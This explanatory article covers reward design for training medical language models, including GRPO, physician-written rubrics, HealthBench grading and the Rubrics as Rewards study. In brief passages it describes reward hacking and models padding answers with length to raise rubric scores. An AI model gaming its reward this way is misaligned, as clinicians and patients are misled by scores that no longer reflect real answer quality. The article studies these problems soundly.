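# Verifiable rewards for clinical language models: training on medical guidelines and physician-validated checklists

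## How a reward trains a medical language model

A language model that answers medical questions has usually been through several rounds of training. Early rounds teach it to continue text and to imitate written examples. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model answers the same question several times, a check outside the model gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't require anyone to write a perfect answer for the model to copy, but someone has to decide how to score the answers.

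In mathematics and programming, deciding whether to reward an answer is easy, because software can compare it with the known solution or run a program against tests. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An early version of that model earned rewards only for a correct final answer and the required layout, and during training its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Medical exam questions have answer keys too, but most questions from patients and clinicians do not. For those questions, developers of clinical models have built rewards mainly from practice guidelines and from checklists that physicians write or edit.

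### The training loop

Clinical work mostly borrows its training method from mathematics as well. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. For each question the model writes a group of answers: 64 in that paper, 16 for DeepSeek-R1, eight in *InfiMed2* (2026), a medical model that also reads images. Sampling has a random element, so the answers differ. Each gets a reward *r*, and the procedure turns the rewards into advantages:

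$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a careless sentence in an answer with a positive advantage also becomes more likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions.

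An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

The model learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If all eight answers score 0.9, or all eight score 0.2, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) handled such ties by having a separate judge compare the answers in pairs. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. This raised their model's score from 36.40 to 38.98 on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of a benchmark with physician-written criteria. They trained each variant once, so some of that gain could be due to chance.

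### From answer keys to judgement

Exact matching works for multiple-choice questions because the examiner has already written four or five options and marked one as correct, so a program can compare letters. InfiMed2's reward is 90% accuracy and 10% correct format.

Exact matching doesn't work for open-ended advice. Two good replies to a worried parent may share hardly a sentence, and exact matching would mark both wrong. A reply can also be correct but incomplete, or sound except for one dangerous line. Developers can use a range of looser checks instead, and each one further down the table relies more on judgement.

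| Check | Where the score comes from | Example, for a question about a child's medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A program compares the answer with a stored one | Picking the product that contains acetaminophen from four options |
| Rule | A program computes or looks up what is allowed | The day's total stays under the limit on the label |
| Claim against a source | A program or model looks for a passage that supports the statement | The dosing interval in the reply agrees with the label |
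| Criterion | A grader, which is another language model, decides whether a statement about the answer holds | "Tells the parent not to give both medicines" |
| Learned score | A reward model outputs a number it has learned to predict from past judgements | One number for the whole reply |

Rules can supply rewards for more medical tasks than one might expect. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), the model earns its reward only if the final number of a medical calculation is right. Drug labels also supply rules. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about adult doses of acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen and marked the replies against label limits. For 42 of the questions, the correct reply was that the question couldn't be answered, usually because it left out a detail such as the time of the last dose. Two older models,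 Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, got almost the same share right, 53.0% and 54.3%, but approved 14.0% and 48.2% of the forbidden doses. A reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one would score these two models almost equally.

Less strictly verifiable rewards include learned scores, which DeepSeek-R1's developers used for general helpfulness and safety. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by an earlier DeepSeek model. They did not use such models for mathematics and code because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. Even for general requests, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

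The word "verifiable" is used for nearly all of this range, so it is not a reliable guide for readers of the medical literature. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the term for deterministic checks, such as exact matches and unit tests, and calls tasks that need a rubric (a list of criteria, usually weighted) "non-verifiable". *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) applies "verifiable reward" to a score that a language model produces by judging rubric items. In medicine, *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for rewards on faithfulness and comprehensiveness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) counts references, rubrics and rule-based evaluators as verifiable feedback, but warns that a measurable signal does not make the learned behaviour clinically appropriate.

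The loose uses of "verifiable" all imply that someone else could rerun the check and expect much the same result. Modern graders meet this standard. In *Rubricon* (2026), the model GPT-5 mini graded the same answers eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. But a grader can also repeat the same mistake. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists exact matching, a mathematics checker and code execution as verifiers, alongside a small language model that replies "yes" or "no". The small model marks the medical exam questions. Its randomness is switched off so that its output hardly varies, but this doesn't make its verdicts correct.

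### Clinical guidelines as a source

Clinical practice guidelines are the obvious source of a standard for grading medical answers. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines them as statements with recommendations for patient care that rest on a systematic review of the evidence and on weighing the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Under its standards, guideline writers should word strong recommendations so that others can evaluate compliance, which is close to what a reward designer wants.

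A guideline needs a lot of work before it can serve as a reward. For example, *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) translates into program code a recommendation from NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England. Under this recommendation, doctors should offer a particular kind of CT scan to people who have pancreatic abnormalities on a scan and no jaundice. If the diagnosis is still unclear, they should offer a PET/CT scan, an ultrasound-guided tissue sample, or both. To check an answer against this recommendation, a program needs data on whether the patient has jaundice, whether the CT has been done, and what it found. At the last step, it also has to accept three different answers as correct.

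Recommendations also differ in strength. NICE writes "offer" where the evidence of benefit is clear and strong, and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels using GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence, make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which concerns failing lung transplants, says that all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation, but a substantial number would turn down a conditional one. A reward that marks every departure from a recommendation as an error will penalize answers that are right for the people who would turn it down.

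Guidelines also have exceptions and go out of date. The *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines* describe their recommendations as guidance for typical patients that cannot account for every individual circumstance. The Institute of Medicine calls for a revision whenever, for instance, new evidence shows that a recommended treatment does serious harm. A model trained on the old edition will keep giving outdated advice until someone rebuilds the reward and retrains it.

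Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, identify two further difficulties that remain even when the encoding is perfect. Several valid routes through a guideline can lead to the same decision, so a reward that compares the model's reasoning with one annotated route penalises the others. A valid route can also end in something that doesn't answer the question, such as a test to order. Their method, GUIDER, generates several candidate routes for each case and rewards reasoning that resembles them, but only if the final answer is right. On MedGUIDE, a benchmark from cancer guidelines, it scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for guideline adherence, about three points above the best competing method on each. GUIDER still depends partly on the annotated route, because it weights each candidate by how many steps the two share. A valid candidate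 that shares none adds nothing to the reward.

### From criteria to one number

Most designers break the standard into criteria, each worth some points, and let a grader decide which ones an answer meets. The usual rule for adding up the verdicts is a weighted sum:

$$R = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{points of the criteria met}}{\text{total positive points}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Clipping matters because some criteria carry negative points, for harmful content, and could otherwise drag the total below zero.

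Suppose a parent asks whether a three-year-old who is taking acetaminophen can also have a cold medicine that combines several drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Should You Give Kids Medicine for Coughs and Colds?* gives almost exactly this pairing as an example of how cold medicines harm children, since both products may contain acetaminophen. An illustrative rubric for the answer has six criteria worth 5 points each, for a total of 30.

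| Criterion (5 points each) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that both products contain acetaminophen | met | not met |
| Asks what doses the child has already had | met | met |
| Says not to give both | not met | not met |
| Gives the dosing interval | not met | met |
| Advises fluids | not met | met |
| Says when to call a doctor | not met | met |
| **Reward** | **10/30 = 0.33** | **20/30 = 0.67** |

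If these two answers form the whole group, their mean is 0.5 and each lies 0.167 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.167. Answer A gets an advantage of −1 and answer B gets +1. The update makes replies like B more likely and replies like A less likely. The size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages in a group of two, so rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 would also produce −1 and +1. These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a system for locating findings in medical images. Zhu and colleagues use the sample version, which would give −0.71 and +0.71.

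The rubric can reward only what its author thought to list. According to the FDA, manufacturers label children's cough and cold products as unsuitable under the age of four. None of the six criteria includes that warning, so an answer would earn no reward for giving it.

Small changes to how points are added up change what the model learns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also awards points for each negative criterion an answer avoids, and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring their signs. If the example also had a criterion worth −10 for telling the parent to give both medicines, a blank reply would score 0 under the clipped formula but 10/40, or 0.25, under this one. The weights in the paper's data were all positive, so the two formulas gave the same scores there.

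A met-or-not-met verdict also gives the same zero to an answer that omits the dosing interval and one that gets it wrong. Zhu and colleagues had their grader choose between correct (+1), missing (0) and wrong (−1). This raised their model's score on HealthBench-Hard from 32.71 to 36.40 before they added the tie-breaking judge. Averaging these grades still loses information. In their example, two correct statements and one wrong one average 1/3, and so do one correct statement and two omissions.

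### Measuring whether a grader is right

All of this depends on the grader's verdicts, so researchers compare them with those of clinicians. Raw agreement is a poor guide when most criteria are met. Suppose a clinician and a grader each judge the same 100 criteria:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician: met** | 76 | 4 |
| **Clinician: not met** | 12 | 8 |

They agree on 84 of 100, which sounds respectable. Yet of the 20 criteria that the clinician found unmet, the grader let 12 through.

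Macro F1 shows this by scoring each verdict separately and averaging the two scores. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of times both raters gave it, divided by the number of times the clinician gave it plus the number of times the grader did. That is 152/168, or 0.90, for "met" and 16/32, or 0.50, for "not met", so the macro F1 is 0.70. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) explains that both verdicts matter in checking rubrics because a wrong "met" and a wrong "not met" each do damage.

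Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The clinician marks 80% of the criteria as met and the grader marks 88%, so by chance they would agree on 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728 of the criteria. Their observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728), or 0.41. A grader that marked every criterion as met would reach 80% raw agreement, but its macro F1 would be 0.44 and its kappa zero.

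When the labels are more evenly spread, kappa is closer to the raw agreement rate. The two people who labelled the dosing questions for Kousar and colleagues agreed on 96.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.945. Graders of open answers do less well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three of the strongest models of early 2026 with human graders in medicine and science and found macro F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81, roughly the level at which human graders agree with one another.

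## HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models, not to train them. Most later clinical rewards copy its format or are evaluated on it, so they share many of its strengths and weaknesses. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending in a message the model must answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of similar design, reports that the benchmark has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The 262 physicians who wrote the criteria had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties.

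### Conversations, criteria and points

Most of the conversations are synthetic. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, physicians listed situations worth testing and a language model wrote conversations to match. OpenAI then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians wrote a rubric for each remaining conversation.

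HealthBench groups conversations into seven themes by what makes them difficult: emergencies, missing context, medical uncertainty, health in different parts of the world, tasks with health data, the choice between lay and professional language, and how much detail to give. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, depending on whether it measures accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A conversation about chest pain might belong to the emergency theme and have criteria on several axes.

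Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score for one answer is the weighted sum described above. HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations, so a harmful answer can score below zero and lower the average. A reward that clips every answer at zero gives a useless answer and a dangerous one the same score.

Physicians wrote nearly every criterion to fit a single conversation. In one, a user has found a 70-year-old neighbour unresponsive but still breathing, and a response earns points for telling the user to call an ambulance or emergency number immediately.

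The 34 consensus criteria are more general. One is "this answer contains no factually incorrect information" (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026, *Position*). A criterion was applied to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it was relevant. They did not have to agree on whether a particular answer met it, and they often disagreed.

OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Consensus uses only the consensus criteria, on 3,671 conversations. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations on which the best models of the time scored below 32%. In a chart from later in 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench Hard scores of 31.6% for o3 and 46.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 0.0%, which is probably a negative average clipped to zero.

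### Checking the grader against physicians

Physicians can't read every answer from every model, so OpenAI had its model GPT-4.1 grade them. To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI asked physicians to judge a large sample of answers against the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting data, which contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer to one conversation, paired with one criterion. Most cases have two verdicts, and none has more than five.

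As the grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, since 77.0% of the verdicts were "met". The physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. OpenAI concluded that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves.

The validation behind the 0.709 covers only the 34 consensus criteria, because comparing physicians requires many verdicts on the same wording. It leaves out the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation, the kind most later rewards imitate. Those may well be easier to grade, since checking whether an answer mentions an ambulance takes less judgement than checking whether all of its facts are right.

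Agreeing with physicians also doesn't make the grader accurate. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| | Both physicians: no errors | Physicians split | Both physicians: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1: no errors** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1: errors** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

They point out that these counts are consistent with very different levels of accuracy. If GPT-4.1 is right only where both physicians agree with it, its accuracy is 66.2%, against about 88% for the physicians. If GPT-4.1 is always right, the physicians are 78.5% accurate. Both assumptions are extreme, but the agreement figures can't rule out either one.

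The right-hand column matters most for training, and it shows that GPT-4.1 was more lenient about factual errors than the physicians. Of the 451 answers in which both physicians found an error, GPT-4.1 passed 246, or 55%. It still agreed with the physicians about as well overall as they agreed with each other, because they often didn't confirm each other's findings of error. When one physician reported an error, the other did so only 42% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4.1. When one physician found no error, GPT-4.1 agreed more often than the second physician did. These two differences nearly cancel, and the macro F1 calculated from the table is about 0.62 for GPT-4.1 against the physicians and 0.63 for the physicians against each other.

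### Why physicians disagree

Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of the cases. Because most verdicts were "met", much of their agreement could be due to chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas set out to find where the disagreement comes from. They first modelled each verdict *y* (1 for met, 0 for not met) as a sum:

$$y = \text{overall average} + \text{physician effect} + \text{criterion effect} + \text{remainder}$$

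Differences in how strict physicians generally were accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences in how hard the criteria generally were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither effect accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement about the same answer, because the model has no term for the individual answer. It also includes any inconsistency in a single physician's judgement, but the size of that part is unknown because no physician graded the same case twice.

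The study therefore also modelled what predicts whether physicians grading the same case will disagree. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the statistical method. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians grading within their own specialty did not disagree less either, but this was a weak test because each physician's specialty had to be guessed from the cases they graded.

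Physicians disagreed more about criteria that call for a value judgement than about factual ones, but wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. A statistical model given features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion predicted which cases physicians would disagree on only slightly better than chance. Models given numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

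Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers. They split on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the verdicts on an answer's quality were favourable, compared with 1.9% where more than 94% were. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since physicians who nearly always say "met" have little room to disagree. The pattern remained when quality was estimated without the verdict in question, but it explained only about 3% of the variance.

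Missing information had the clearest effect. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases that split physicians | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

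If a user asks about a rash without mentioning its duration or a fever, one physician may expect the answer to ask for these details, while another may accept general advice. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians seem to agree well enough on what makes a good reply, such as admitting the uncertainty. The estimate for these cases is 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect remains possible. The uncertainty labels, including those for missing information, explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement.

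### What this means for a reward

Such verdicts are a noisy reward signal for training. At the disagreement rate above, two physicians grading the same answer on 11 criteria would disagree on two or three of them. If the criteria carry equal weight and the disagreements fall randomly in both directions, the two scores would typically differ by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effect on training depends on the kind of grading error. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a grader that is equally generous to every answer in a group does no harm. This is one reason not to put much effort into identifying unusually strict or lenient physicians. Random errors do more damage because they can reverse the ranking of two similar answers. Over thousands of questions they largely average out, so they slow training more than they misdirect it.

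A grader that regularly overlooks factual errors gives a wrong answer the same credit as a right one, so training doesn't discourage the error. More training questions won't fix this, because selective errors don't average out. The 246 overlooked errors are therefore more worrying for a reward designer than the 1,258 cases on which the physicians disagreed.

Borderline answers are a particular problem for GRPO. A model's answers to one question tend to be similar, so their ranking depends on the few criteria where they differ, and many of those will be hard to judge. Nobody has used the HealthBench data to measure disagreement within such groups of answers, but it is probably higher than the overall 22.5%.

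The findings on missing context suggest that adding the missing details to the training conversations would be a cheaper remedy than hiring more physicians. But real patients leave out details too, and a good model should learn to ask for them. Physicians disagreed most, in 30.0% of cases, on the group of criteria about seeking context. Removing every incomplete question would make the rewards cleaner but lose the chance to teach the model to ask for missing details. It would be better to keep some incomplete questions and have physicians settle beforehand which details an answer must ask for. The findings give no similar reason to drop questions on which the medical evidence is uncertain.

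### Expert opinion or guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench's criteria rely on expert opinion when they should rely on stronger clinical evidence. They warn that this could build regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into the standard. They think the danger is greatest in low- and middle-income countries, because local guidelines there may differ from the advice a rubric rewards and the benchmark includes little on neglected tropical diseases.

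They propose rewards tied to version-controlled clinical guidelines, so that anyone can see which edition a criterion came from and update it when the guideline changes. Criteria with stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE, would carry more weight, and the rules would allow exceptions where the local context calls for them. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a benchmark generated from guidelines, makes the related criticism that physicians chose the HealthBench criteria and their weights without transparently explaining why one point matters more than another.

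OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, but later findings are relevant to the dispute. The small physician effect shows that individual strictness had little influence on the verdicts. This addresses only part of the concern about individual habits, because it covers how physicians graded answers, not how they wrote criteria. It also doesn't address regional bias. If most physicians in the sample share a habit that is wrong for rural Kenya, they will agree with one another, and analyzing disagreement won't reveal the problem.

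Kaul and Khurshid come closest to a reply, although they draw a different conclusion from their findings. In HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, they traced about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document. If the original HealthBench is similar, physician-written criteria are much closer to guidelines than the phrase "expert opinion" suggests, and the main thing they lack is a recorded link to the source.

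Kaul and Khurshid see this closeness as a problem. Large studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians who write or grade criteria fall back on official documents instead of using their full experience. They describe an 87-year-old heart patient whose swollen ankles were a side effect of one of her drugs. Her physician stopped that drug and reduced her diuretic, but OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended increasing the diuretic. They want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment.

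A single case can't show how often guidelines mislead, and some departures from guidelines in practice are mistakes. Mutisya and colleagues have the stronger argument on dosing, treatment choice and other matters that guidelines cover well. Guidelines are less help in judging whether a reply is clear or kind, and Kaul and Khurshid themselves accept people as the final judges of qualities such as empathy.

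Linking criteria to published recommendations has since become more practical. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes an automated process that turns 436 documents from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians, into criteria and patient scenarios. Of these documents, 82 are international editions paired with American ones on topics where recommendations differ by region. The process also covers guideline updates. This approach reduces the role of expert opinion but does not remove it, because BMJ Best Practice uses expert opinion where evidence is scarce.

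### HealthBench Professional and the price of length

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. It has 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, and Kaul and Khurshid count 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. The benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). About a third of the conversations come from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. OpenAI also included difficult cases at 3.5 times their natural rate, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model fails at 40% of ordinary clinical work.

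At the launch, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 had outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This comparison measures how well the model and the physicians met the rubrics, and doesn't show that patients would do better with the model.

The main change in scoring is a penalty for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by adding text that a busy clinician doesn't need. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and fitted a straight line. Answers averaging 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points, and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) applies the method to all four versions of the benchmark, with these results for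 the ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Version | Points lost per 500 extra characters | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 1,450 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 1,511 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 2,894 | 56.6 | 54.0 |

On HealthBench Professional, for example, the answers were 894 characters over the limit. The penalty is 894/500 × 1.47, or 2.6 points, which lowers the score from 56.6 to 54.0.

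The penalties show how much length alone can raise a score. GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score on the main benchmark was 3.6 points above that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Without the adjustment, a model could gain about as much by writing 600 more characters per answer. Length matters most on HealthBench Hard and hardly at all on the consensus criteria, where scores are already close to the maximum. The 2025 scores were not adjusted for length, so comparing GPT-5's 46.2% on HealthBench Hard with the 31.4 in the table is little help in judging which model gives better advice.

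A rubric reward without a length penalty encourages the same padding during training. Copying OpenAI's penalty would help, but OpenAI estimated it from models that had been told to write longer or shorter responses. A model trained to maximize the reward might find additions that earn more points per character than the penalty subtracts.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional for models from three companies:

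| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a request, Claude Opus 5 answered instead. The GPT-5.6 Sol in this table is a slightly different version from the one in ChatGPT, and each score is the best at any level of reasoning effort, which may explain why its score is higher than the 54.0 above. GPT-5.4 could favour answers in its own style over those of OpenAI's competitors, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

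### What OpenAI has said about training

OpenAI has said a lot about using physicians' rubrics to measure its models but very little about using them as rewards. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and criteria that "help researchers measure" the quality of answers. The company also credits the physicians with helping to improve ChatGPT's responses, but doesn't say whether the rubrics are used as a training reward or only to show researchers what needs work.

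The August 2026 document on GPT-5.6 is no more specific. OpenAI lists public internet data, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers as sources of training data, but doesn't mention health rubrics. If OpenAI trains its models on rubrics like HealthBench's, their scores above partly reflect practice at satisfying that kind of grader, and readers outside the company can't tell how much.

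## Rubrics as Rewards and Health-SCORE: criteria written by a language model

OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses health rubrics such as HealthBench's as a training reward, but other developers have published how they train on similar rubrics. A rubric has to be better for training than for testing, because a poor criterion in training changes the model itself, whereas in a benchmark it only makes the score less accurate. Training also needs far more questions. Physicians spent 11 months on HealthBench, and few developers can repeat that for every new training set.

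Two months after HealthBench, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which a language model wrote the criteria instead. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies training data.

### How the model writes a rubric

The medical training set has 20,166 questions from public collections. About half ask for a diagnosis and 16% concern treatment. OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini received each question with its reference answer and had to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so most were close to the minimum.

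The model is prompted to write criteria that a reader without medical knowledge could check. One example in the prompt requires an answer to name a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. The medical fact is in the criterion, so the grader doesn't have to know it. The model also assigns each criterion an importance category, which the training code turns into a weight.

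| Category | Meaning | Share of the medical criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | A fact or safety check without which the answer is invalid | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity | 34.1% | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 22.1% | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | 13.1% | 0.8 |

Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance. But by their definition, either a human expert or a stronger language model may have written a reference answer, so some of that guidance could come from a model.

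### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The paper compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The first, explicit aggregation, is the weighted sum described earlier. The grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight.

In the earlier question about a child's cold medicine, suppose the two warnings (that both products contain acetaminophen, and not to give both) are essential, the advice on fluids is optional and the other three criteria are important. The weights add up to 4.4. Answer A gives one of the warnings and asks about earlier doses, which earns 1.7/4.4, or 0.39. Answer B gives neither warning but meets the other four criteria, which earns 2.4/4.4, or 0.55. The rubric-writing prompt defines an answer as invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but under the formula the answer loses only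 that criterion's points.

In implicit aggregation, the grader receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The grader could reasonably rate answer B at 2 for leaving out both warnings, but it doesn't have to, and a developer can't tell from a rating of 7 which criteria produced it. An implicit reward is therefore closer to an overall judgment guided by the rubric than to a checklist score.

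Pitfalls need care under either rule. The published prompt has the model writing the criteria describe the mistake ("Does not mention ...") and give it a negative weight. The explicit formula uses a positive weight and assumes the criterion describes avoiding the mistake. A developer who reused both without rewording the pitfalls would reward the model being trained for making those mistakes.

### Results in medicine

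Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The scores here are out of 100 and come from tests on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2 |
| None (Alibaba's own instruction-trained version) | 23.6 |
| Four general criteria for every question, explicit | 24.7 |
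| Holistic judge, rating from 1 to 10 | 24.9 |
| Model-written rubric, explicit | 25.6 (o3-mini), 29.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Holistic judge that also sees the reference answer | 31.6 |
| Model-written rubric, implicit | 31.1 (o3-mini), 31.9 (GPT-4o) |

The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of 28%, from 24.9 with the plain holistic judge to 31.9. The conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises it to 31%. But a judge that simply saw the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubric, so most of the gain in this experiment came from the reference answer. Rewriting that answer as a rubric added at most 0.4 points.

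Rubrics did better in a second experiment, which used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and testing. These conversations come with physicians' criteria, and most also have an ideal answer that clinicians vetted, so the team could compare human and model-written rubrics directly.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4 |
| Holistic judge | 23.9 |
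| Holistic judge that also sees the reference answer | 31.7 |
| o3-mini rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| o3-mini rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9 |

All three rubric rewards used implicit aggregation. Giving o3-mini the reference answer when it wrote the rubrics raised the score by about four points. Rubrics written without a reference answer did no better than a judge given the reference, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even this weakest version as significantly ahead. The expert answers were also far more useful for writing rubrics than as text to imitate.

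The gap of 1.1 points could easily be chance, since the paper elsewhere reports a score of 37.2 for what appears to be the same o3-mini setup, so it doesn't show that o3-mini writes better criteria than physicians. But training on physicians' criteria gave no visible advantage, even though physicians had also written the test.

Gunjal and colleagues call expert guidance crucial, which may be too strong. They tested six models as rubric writers without reference answers, and the scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2. GPT-4o scored highest, less than a point below the physicians' rubric. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may need the reference answer less, though a reference would still help on questions the rubric writer gets wrong.

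Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation, by 5.5 points with rubrics from o3-mini and 2.2 with rubrics from GPT-4o. The team attributes this to the grader's ability to balance the criteria differently for each question, which fixed weights can't do. Removing the weights under implicit aggregation made little difference, changing the score from 37.2 to 37.6. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 35.6.

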